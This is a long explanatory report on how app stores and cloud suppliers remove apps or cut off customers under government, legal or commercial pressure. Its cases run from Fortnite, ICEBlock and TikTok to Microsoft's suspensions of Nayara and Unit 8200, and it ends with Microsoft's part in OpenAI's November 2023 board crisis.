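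Delisting damaged Fortnite much more on the iPhone than on Android. Installed copies still opened, but when Epic released a new season two weeks later, iPhone players could not install it or join friends who were playing it on other devices. Android players could download the new version from Epic's website.

Epic lost most of its case against Apple in September 2021. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had been entitled to close Epic's developer account, but she ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple refused to readmit Fortnite while appeals continued.

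In early 2024, Epic's Swedish subsidiary obtained a developer account to launch a rival iPhone app store under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. Apple closed the account in March, calling Epic untrustworthy and citing its chief executive's public attacks on Apple's plans for complying with the law. The European Commission asked Apple for an explanation, and Apple restored the account within days, after Epic promised to follow the rules. Fortnite returned to European iPhones that August through Epic's own store.

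In the United States, Apple responded to the 2021 order by charging a commission of up to 27 percent on purchases made through links to outside websites. On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and barred any commission on such purchases. Epic resubmitted Fortnite, but Apple did not decide whether to accept it until she told the company to resolve the matter or send the responsible official to court. The game came back on 20 May 2025, after 57 months away. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but ruled that the ban on any commission went too far, and sent the question of a permissible fee back to her.

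Google did worse in court than Apple, although it had left developers more ways to distribute apps outside its store. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly. Epic and Google announced a settlement in November 2025, and Fortnite returned to Google Play in the United States the following month.

Epic could hold out because it earned most of its money on game consoles and personal computers. A developer with only an iPhone app would probably have removed the payment option within a week. Even with its resources, Epic found no commercial substitute for Apple's approval during those years, and Fortnite returned to the iPhone only because of court orders and a new European law.

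### Navalny's voting app, 2021

The Russian government pressured the app stores through their employees. The imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny had an app that told voters in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Moscow court had declared his organisation extremist in June 2021, and Russian officials demanded that Apple and Google remove the app on the grounds that the organisation was illegal. The companies left it up for weeks.

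Apple and Google removed Alexei Navalny's Smart Voting app from their Russian stores on 17 September 2021, the first day of a three-day parliamentary election. The press reported at the time that the authorities had named employees in Russia whom they would prosecute. The Washington Post later reported that security agents had gone to the Moscow home of a senior Google executive with an ultimatum. Russian law supplied the justification, but the threat to staff appears to have changed the companies' decision.

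An app made for an election loses most of its value when voting ends, so the Russian government needed only a temporary removal. Navalny's team had three days to find a substitute before voting ended. They also published their recommendations in videos and shared documents, but Russian officials pursued those as well.

### TikTok, 2025

Congress, by contrast, wrote the stores into a statute. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Joe Biden signed in April 2024, required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. If it didn't, from 19 January 2025 the act made it illegal for an app store to distribute or update TikTok and for an internet host to support it. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user who gained access as a result. With TikTok's 170 million American users, that comes to a theoretical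 maximum of

170,000,000 × $5,000 = $850 billion.

No supplier could treat that as a cost of doing business. The act put no penalty on users, because it didn't need to.

The Supreme Court upheld the act on 17 January. Late the next evening TikTok shut down its American service, saying its suppliers had no firm assurance that the government would not punish them. The app also disappeared from both stores. On 19 January Donald Trump, who was to take office the next day, promised on social media that companies that helped TikTok would face no liability. The service returned around midday, after roughly 14 hours.

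Apple and Google waited much longer than TikTok's hosts, which had accepted the president-elect's word despite facing the same penalty under the same act. The two companies restored TikTok on 13 February, after the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured them in writing that the Justice Department would not pursue them. In the meantime, people who already had the app could still use it but not update it, and TikTok began offering Android users a direct download from its website.

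Trump's assurances left the act in force. He repeatedly postponed its enforcement, but suppliers had to trust that neither his administration nor a later one would change course. The uncertainty ended in January 2026, when a deal closed that gave a new joint venture control of TikTok's American business. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The threat to TikTok's suppliers had produced a change of ownership, although a year later than Congress intended and on terms the executive branch negotiated.

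### ICEBlock and Eyes Up, 2025 to 2026

The government cited no statute that required Apple to remove ICEBlock, and no penalty for Apple is on the public record. The app showed users reports of ICE agents within five miles and deleted each report after a few hours. It had about 20,000 users in late June 2025. CNN featured it on 30 June, and by October more than a million people had signed up.

Officials first threatened the developer and the broadcaster. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, suggested that the ICEBlock app looked like obstruction of justice, and Bondi warned Aaron to "watch out". Apple kept the app in its store for three months. Then on 2 October Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it that day, along with similar apps.

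Apple told Aaron that information from law enforcement showed ICEBlock had breached guideline 1.1.1, which bans defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. The guideline covers content "likely to" harm a targeted person or group. Apple wrote that ICEBlock's information "can be used to" harm officers, a lower standard that would also cover the police reports in Waze and Apple's own maps. Aaron replied that nothing in the app had changed since Apple's lawyers vetted it. The next day, Apple repeated its reason but did not disclose the information it had received from law enforcement.

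Apple may have had its own reasons for removing ICEBlock. On 24 September a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas, and officials blamed apps like ICEBlock, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation says no evidence supports this. The shooting might have led Apple to reconsider the app, but Apple removed it eight days later, on the day of Bondi's call. Apple had never publicly reported removing an app at the request of the US government, although it reported removing more than 1,700 at the request of other governments in 2024.

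The removal stopped an update Aaron had planned for October. He also abandoned an Android version, even though he could have offered it from his own website, because Google was removing similar apps and he expected it to refuse his.

Aaron sued Bondi, Noem and other officials in Washington on 8 December 2025. He did not sue Apple, which as a private company may choose what its store carries. The government asked the court to dismiss the case. As of mid-November 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Aaron v. Bondi* listed no decision on that request.

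A similar lawsuit moved faster. Mark Hodges of Indiana runs Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE operations. He says it gives no live locations. Apple removed it under the same guideline it had used to remove ICEBlock, and rejected his appeal. In February 2026 he and Kassandra Rosado, whose Facebook group about ICE sightings Meta had taken down, sued in Chicago. In April Judge Jorge Alonso found they would probably win. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* forbids officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to demand that Facebook suppress Rosado's group or to pressure it to do so.

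The government settled the case in November 2026. Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported that the settlement made the injunction permanent and that the government had to notify Apple and Meta of the ruling. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) also reported the settlement.

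Hodges won his case, but his app did not return to the App Store. The judge could not compel Apple or Facebook to restore anything, according to *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. An injunction against officials removes the government pressure, but Apple can still leave its decision in place. In mid-November, Focal News listed only the Eyes Up website and Google Play as places to get the app.

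### Persuasion and coercion in US law

American lawyers call informal government pressure on a private company to suppress speech "jawboning". Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to remove someone's speech, but they may not threaten it. The Supreme Court unanimously applied that rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in May 2024.

Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she publicly urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's main gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The public appeal alone might have counted as persuasion, but the alleged private offer made her leniency depend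 on punishing a group whose views she opposed.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reproduces the core of the opinion, in which the Supreme Court reaffirmed its 1963 decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. In that case, a Rhode Island commission had sent warnings about "objectionable" books to their distributor rather than their publishers. A distributor has less reason than a publisher to fight for any one title, and Apple has even less reason to fight for one free app among the many in its store.

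Courts ask whether a person could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They commonly consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. These factors are a guide, and a threat can be unlawful even if the official never states the penalty.

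When the Court ruled for the NRA in *Vullo*, it assumed, without deciding, that the NRA's allegations were true, because the lower court had dismissed the suit before any trial (The Regulatory Review, *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case*, 2024). In 2025 the Second Circuit appeals court dismissed the suit again, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. It relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear. That defence shouldn't hinder Aaron, who wants a declaration and an injunction, not damages.

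Applied to ICEBlock, the four considerations give a mixed result:

- **Wording.** Bondi said that she had "demanded" removal and later said she hoped Apple and Google would "continue to comply". Both expressions suggest an order more than a request.
- **Power.** Bondi ran the Justice Department, which had been suing Apple for monopolisation since March 2024. Few officials had more ability to hurt the company.
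- **Perception.** Apple has said only that it acted on safety information from law enforcement. Its speed, after three months of inaction, suggests that the call mattered, but not whether Apple was frightened or convinced.
- **Consequences.** No public statement by Bondi threatens Apple with anything specific. The government has not released its communications with the company.

The government relies heavily on the absence of a threat. *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that alleging officials "demanded" something is not enough by itself to state a claim under *Vullo*, where the NRA alleged a direct threat of regulatory consequences. It also offers what it calls an obvious alternative explanation, that Apple received new evidence of danger, looked again at its guidelines and made its own decision. It adds that Apple had hesitated over the app from the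 start, since it rejected the first submission.

A second 2024 Supreme Court case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, creates a separate obstacle. Social media users sued Biden administration officials, saying they had pressured social networks into suppressing the users' posts. The Court ruled that the users lacked standing, the legal right to bring the suit, partly because the networks had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before the officials contacted them. Aaron is in a better position on this point because Apple had approved ICEBlock and carried it for about six months, and removed it only after the government contacted the company.

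*Murthy* also requires anyone who seeks an injunction to show a substantial risk of future harm. The government points out that Aaron has alleged no contact between officials and Apple since October 2025. His lawyers answer that the threats continue, and that Apple would be much more likely to restore the app if the government withdrew them. The future-harm requirement may be the weaker half of his case. Officials have no reason to contact a company again if it gives in immediately, so a strict reading of the requirement would give the most protection to officials whose pressure worked the first time.

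Alonso found similar evidence sufficient in the Eyes Up case. He noted that Bondi boasted of getting the apps taken down and soon afterwards said the government was "not going to stop at just arresting the violent criminals". He treated this and a comparable statement by Noem as "thinly veiled threats". His ruling does not bind the judge in Washington, and no appeals court will review it because the government settled.

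Calvert (2026) wrote in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* that another lawsuit of this kind was inevitable after the two 2024 decisions. The ICEBlock case is harder for the plaintiff than *Vullo* because the NRA could describe what the regulator had told Lloyd's, while Aaron does not know what Bondi's department told Apple. The public evidence makes coercion plausible, which should be enough to survive a motion to dismiss if the court accepts that he has standing. To prove coercion, he would probably need the communications themselves or testimony from Apple.

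### Requests to remove Grok and DeepSeek

On 9 January 2026, three Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google asking them to remove the social network X and the chatbot Grok from their app stores. Users of X had been prompting Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and in some cases of children. The senators wanted both apps removed until the companies had dealt with the problem, and pointed out how quickly the stores had removed ICEBlock.

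Neither store removed either app that month. X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in several countries were also putting pressure on X, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, so the changes can't be credited to the senators or the stores alone. Apple or Google may also have warned xAI privately, which would not show in a public listing.

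The senators' letter was persuasion under *Vullo*, because individual senators cannot prosecute or fine Apple, and members of the minority party cannot easily pass a law against it. The content they objected to was also far closer to what the stores' written rules ban than ICEBlock's map was, since both companies prohibit sexual exploitation and Apple's guidelines name "overtly sexual" material.

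In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner made a more formal request against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, reporting it to Apple and Google as illegal content and saying it unlawfully sent users' data to China. The commissioner filed the report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to examine such reports and decide on them promptly. A platform can disagree with a report, but ignoring a well-founded one can expose it to liability.

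A store's decision about whether to remove an app may depend more on the consequences for the store than on its rules. ICEBlock was free and earned nothing for Aaron or Apple, and the official who wanted it removed led a department that was suing Apple. X had hundreds of millions of users and an owner with influence in Washington and money for lawsuits, and the politicians who wanted it removed were out of power.

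## Cloud services withdrawn from armies, courts and companies

When an app store delists an app, people who already have it can usually keep using it. Customers of a cloud company have less protection, because the software runs on the supplier's machines and their files are often stored there too. Amazon cut off the publisher WikiLeaks in 2010. In 2025 Microsoft cut off an Indian oil refiner and withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit. An international prosecutor also lost his Microsoft email account that year, and it is still disputed who disconnected him.

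### What a cloud supplier can disable and see

Cloud companies mainly sell infrastructure (rented servers and storage, such as AWS or Microsoft's Azure) and office software, such as the email, documents and video calls in Microsoft 365. A supplier can withdraw a little or nearly all of either service.

| What the supplier withdraws | What stops | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|
| One person's account | That person's email, files and calls | Everyone else's service |
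| A single service, such as speech recognition | Whatever depends on it | Stored data and other services |
| Storage | Every program that needs the data | Copies kept elsewhere |
| The whole organisation's subscription | Email, shared documents and sign-in, all at once | Desktop programs, until their licence check fails |
| Support and updates | Nothing at first | Working software that grows less secure |

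Losing Microsoft accounts can do more damage than the table shows, because many organisations also use them to sign in to other companies' software.

Suppliers can cut off a customer's service but have only a limited view of how the customer uses it. They can see how much storage a customer uses, in which data centre, and which AI services it pays for. But they have usually promised not to read the stored files, and cannot read them if only the customer holds the encryption keys. Microsoft (2025) said in a statement about its work for Israel that it also cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what they do on another company's cloud. A supplier that wants to enforce its usage policy may therefore have to rely on outsiders to find out what a customer is doing.

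### WikiLeaks, 2010

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing from a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, and WikiLeaks moved the site to Amazon's servers, which could absorb the attacks. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, read about the move in the press. They asked Amazon for an explanation on 30 November, and the next morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting the site.

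Lieberman announced the removal, called it the right decision and urged every other company that hosted WikiLeaks to do the same. Amazon said nothing until the next day. It then called reports that a government inquiry had prompted the removal "inaccurate", in a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010). It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service, which required customers to control the rights to their content and to publish nothing that would injure others. WikiLeaks replied on Twitter that Amazon's account did not match the public record, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

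Amazon's first reason was weak, since US copyright law does not protect documents written by the federal government. Its second was stronger, because the cables named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. But both reasons had applied since WikiLeaks began using Amazon's servers, and Amazon acted within about a day of hearing from the Senate, so the call probably prompted the decision even if the terms of service justified it. Lieberman could not order Amazon to do anything, but as a committee chairman he could summon its executives to hearings, and he said he would ask the company more about its dealings with WikiLeaks.

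The site was back the same day. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) described a morning of spotty service. WikiLeaks had European hosts available, and its pages were easy to copy. Within days it also lost the company that directed visitors to its web address, and supporters set up hundreds of copies of the site elsewhere. Payment companies did it far more harm. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its donations that December. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said it had lost 95 percent of its revenue as a result and was suspending publication.

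### Nayara Energy, 2025

Nayara Energy runs an Indian refinery that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The European Union included the company in new sanctions against Russia on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's access to its email, Teams and stored files. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data although it had fully paid for its licences.

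The EU had sanctioned Nayara, an Indian company, but Microsoft decided what the sanctions required of it as an American supplier. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law obliged Microsoft to stop serving it. EU sanctions do apply to business that foreign companies conduct inside the EU, and Microsoft does a lot there, so it had reason to be cautious.

Nayara sued, and the Delhi High Court issued notice of the case to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored all services on Wednesday, just before the hearing. Metro Vaartha's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson, who said the company was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU but did not explain why it could now resume a service it had stopped days earlier. The court closed the case without ruling on the dispute and, according to WorldECR (2025), left Nayara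 free to return if the problem recurred.

Rediff (2025) dated the suspension to that same Monday, which would make the outage two days long, but other press reports put its start at about 22 July. During the outage Nayara used email from Rediff, the Indian company that also runs the news site. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions* noted that this gave Nayara working mailboxes but could not recover the messages and files Microsoft held.

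Nayara cut its refinery's output that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts with a sanctioned company, rather than to Microsoft.

### The prosecutor's email, 2025

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 6 February 2025 President Trump responded with an executive order that allowed sanctions on Court officials. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first official sanctioned. Americans and American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions, and a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

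In May the Associated Press, citing Court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Other staff kept their accounts. According to JusticeInfo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied in June that the company had stopped serving the Court.

Smith's denial is compatible with most of the Associated Press report, because he was talking about the Court as a customer and the report was about one man's account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reported that Microsoft accepted that Khan had been disconnected and said it had stayed in contact with the Court throughout. The denial and the report still differ on who disconnected him. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relayed a Belgian report that Microsoft said the Court itself had moved Khan's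 email to Proton. Microsoft later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct its record and maintained that the Court made the decisions about user access, according to a summary in Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

An organisation's own administrators can remove a user, so Microsoft's version is technically plausible. But the Court had little reason to disconnect its own prosecutor except to avoid losing service from an American supplier that faced penalties for serving him. If the Court did make the decision, it probably did so under pressure from the sanctions, and the case would not appear in a count of cut-offs by suppliers.

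The United States sanctioned four of the Court's judges that June and more officials in August. Microsoft told The New York Times that it had not suspended the four judges' email, and that it had changed its policies since February to protect customers in similar situations. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August, told Le Monde that American firms including Amazon and PayPal had closed his personal accounts.

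### Unit 8200, 2025 to 2026

Unit 8200 collects signals intelligence for the Israeli army, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. Its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built the unit a separate area within Azure. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, based on an investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit used this area to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whereas its own servers had held the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza.

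The reporters had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked company documents. Microsoft said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. Its first review, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military broke Microsoft's terms. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, which examined Microsoft's accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the stored data. On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that there was evidence for parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled "specified" subscriptions.

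Employees had been demanding this for months. Protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference in May. In August some occupied Smith's office, and The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel* reported that Microsoft dismissed four workers. Sixty investors had also asked for better checks on how customers used Microsoft's AI. But Microsoft did not give in until the press reported specific facts, and Smith thanked the Guardian for sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The protests may have made the article harder to ignore, and some of its sources were Microsoft people.

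Microsoft continued most of its work for Israel, still supplying the defence ministry with software, translation, other cloud services and protection against cyberattacks. The employees' campaign group objected that Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services to a single unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025).

By then the recordings had probably gone. Sources told the Guardian that the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and appeared to leave the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Moving that much data takes about a week over a dedicated connection of 100 gigabits per second, and about two years over one of 1 gigabit. With a fast connection, the unit could therefore have moved the archive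 in the seven weeks between the article and the cut-off. Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up the data in time and that operations had not suffered, according to Berger (2025), *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*. The officials had good reason to play down any loss, but the timing supports their account.

Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army answered questions about the plan. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a later investigation republished by The Wire, suggests why Amazon would suit the unit. Amazon and Google signed the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus cloud contract with Israel in 2021. According to leaked Israeli documents, the contract forbids them to suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, or they face heavy financial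 penalties. Israeli officials had wanted this clause in case employees, shareholders or foreign courts pressed the companies to stop. The companies' willingness to accept it reportedly helped them beat Microsoft to the contract. Google said its acceptable use policy still governs the work. Amazon said it does not see what customers run on its servers.

The dispute continued to change Microsoft's Israeli business in 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an internal investigation into whether his office had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure. Defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry and Microsoft expected to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year. In June, Microsoft closed the inquiry with its findings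 unchanged and, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) objected that nobody had examined what the recordings contained, and that the summary left out the departures in Israel.

Berger sees technology companies as a useful check on intelligence agencies, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. He also warns that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. So far, Israel has instead turned to other American suppliers, which had reportedly agreed by contract not to cut it off. A supplier's usage policy restrains a government only while the government cannot get a similar service without such a policy. This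 also mattered in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military limits on its Claude models.

### What Europe did about its dependence

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. Khan's loss of his account showed European governments how an order from Washington could affect an institution in Europe. heise online's *Criminal Court* reported calls for European alternatives within days of the first news.

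In October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of email, documents and video calls from Zendis, a company the German government owns. The change affects about 1,800 workstations. Microsoft replied that it valued the Court as a customer and saw nothing to prevent it from continuing the service. Because openDesk is open-source, the Court can run it with any host, and no supplier can revoke its right to use the software. The Court still needs a reliable host and people to maintain the system, and the change does not protect officials' access to bank accounts and credit cards.

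Some governments were making similar changes. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had planned its switch before the Khan case, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's software in October 2025, after about six months' work. In January 2026 France said its civil servants would replace Teams and Zoom with a French video service by 2027.

Microsoft made its main promises to Europe on 30 April 2025, two weeks before the Khan story broke. It promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and to write that commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost in court. A lawsuit could delay an order long enough for customers to move their data, but Microsoft would have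 to obey while it sued unless a judge suspended the order. The commitment also addresses a general shutdown more than sanctions on one person, and it does not keep data from American investigators. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

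Amazon responded by opening a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German management and staff in the EU. Amazon designed it to keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the company's network. But Amazon is an American company, so American courts and sanctions officials can still give it orders.

In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for cloud services to EU institutions, and scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law and foreign suppliers. It also began preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European data-centre capacity and set common rules for public purchases. An earlier attempt to add protection from foreign law to the EU's security certificate for cloud services had stalled because member states disagreed over whether to exclude American companies.

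The EU's Data Act is aimed at commercial lock-in, and its rules on switching cloud suppliers have applied since 12 September 2025. Suppliers cannot require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The old supplier must then normally complete the move within 30 days, though it can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Suppliers may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. Google went further and stopped charging customers in the EU and Britain who use several clouds at once for moving data between its cloud and others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed exempting some older contracts and custom-made services from parts of the switching rules.

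Those rules lower the cost of switching and make it cheaper to keep a second supplier ready, which weakens any later threat. They help a customer much less if the supplier leaves first, because a timetable of weeks or months assumes that the old service keeps running. Closer to Nayara's complaint, the act also presumes that a contract term is unfair if one business imposes it on another and it stops the weaker one from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. An Indian refiner could not normally rely on that rule, and even a European customer might wait longer for a court ruling than Nayara did for its email to be restored.

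## Microsoft and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI depended on Microsoft more heavily in 2023 than any of the customers Microsoft cut off in 2025. It trained its models and ran ChatGPT only on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft was by far its largest investor. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Microsoft took Altman's side. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving. Documents and testimony that have since come out suggest that Microsoft's offer of jobs mattered more than its control over OpenAI's computing power, which commentators emphasized at the time.

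### What Microsoft held and what it lacked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The board owed its duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that investors therefore could not vote directors out the way shareholders normally can.

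Until 2019 OpenAI could also make cloud companies compete for its business. It moved its main work from Amazon to Microsoft in 2016, and when Microsoft found a much larger project too expensive in 2017, OpenAI took that project to Google. Early in 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to emails GeekWire found among more than 200 documents, many of them court exhibits. The 2019 deal ended this competition by making Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in return for a $1 billion investment.

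*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, is the fullest public account of the later contracts. The regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

| Source of influence | What Microsoft had in November 2023 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure | Freedom to walk away, since it had agreed to build OpenAI a series of supercomputers |
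| Money | Commitments of about $13 billion, much of it still unpaid | A claim to profits above the cap |
| Technology | A licence to OpenAI's models, which it could keep running by itself | Rights to any artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work |
| Investor votes | Probably a veto over mergers and changes of structure | A vote on who ran the company |
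| The board | Nothing | A director, or even an observer |

Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported the day after the firing that Microsoft was paying its latest investment in instalments and that a significant portion would come as cloud computing instead of cash. Withholding an instalment might therefore also have meant withholding server time.

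GeekWire describes Microsoft's veto from an OpenAI memo of June 2019, which listed "Major Decisions" such as changing the company's structure, paying out money to partners, merging or dissolving. These needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. But the two companies had replaced the 2019 agreement twice by November 2023, and the British regulator describes the voting rights in the later version only as typical protections for a financial investor. Some form of veto seems to have survived, because a Microsoft executive testified that its approval rights covered OpenAI's change of corporate form in 2025. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include firing a chief executive. But the directors reportedly approached OpenAI's rival Anthropic about a merger during the crisis, and Microsoft may have been able to block one.

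Microsoft had no board seat partly because it never used its right to one. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but the 2023 agreements left that right out. Even a Microsoft director might not have learned of the plan to fire Altman, since the four directors who fired him kept it from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair.

Microsoft needed OpenAI too. It had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming site GitHub, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the company's board to expect a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire. The licence protected the products Microsoft already sold, but Microsoft needed OpenAI's researchers to build the next models.

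### From Friday to Tuesday

Much of the public evidence about Microsoft's part in the crisis comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose and that Microsoft had helped them. GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record selected to support his claims. It quotes Microsoft's executives talking to Altman and to each other, but not to the directors. The Competition and Markets Authority's account is a useful check because it draws on internal documents from both companies, although the authority blacked out many passages for commercial confidentiality.

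On Thursday night the board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired, at noon Pacific time. Scott wrote that she sounded as if she "had been run over by a truck". Other accounts put Microsoft's notice at between one minute and just under an hour before the public announcement. Under any of these accounts, Microsoft had no time to object.

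The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nadella called Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors, who gave him the same explanation and no further detail. Brockman, whom the board had removed as a director, resigned within hours, as did OpenAI's head of research. In a statement on Microsoft's blog that day, Nadella supported Murati and said that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" (Microsoft, 2023). The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis took this as a thinly veiled threat to do without OpenAI, but Microsoft's own customers also needed that reassurance.

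Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had "one idea" and asked him to call. That evening he forwarded a message from Smith, whose lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the company and support Altman "in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk". Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Microsoft had established the subsidiary by Saturday morning, but Smith's message suggests that it had not been formally created that weekend.

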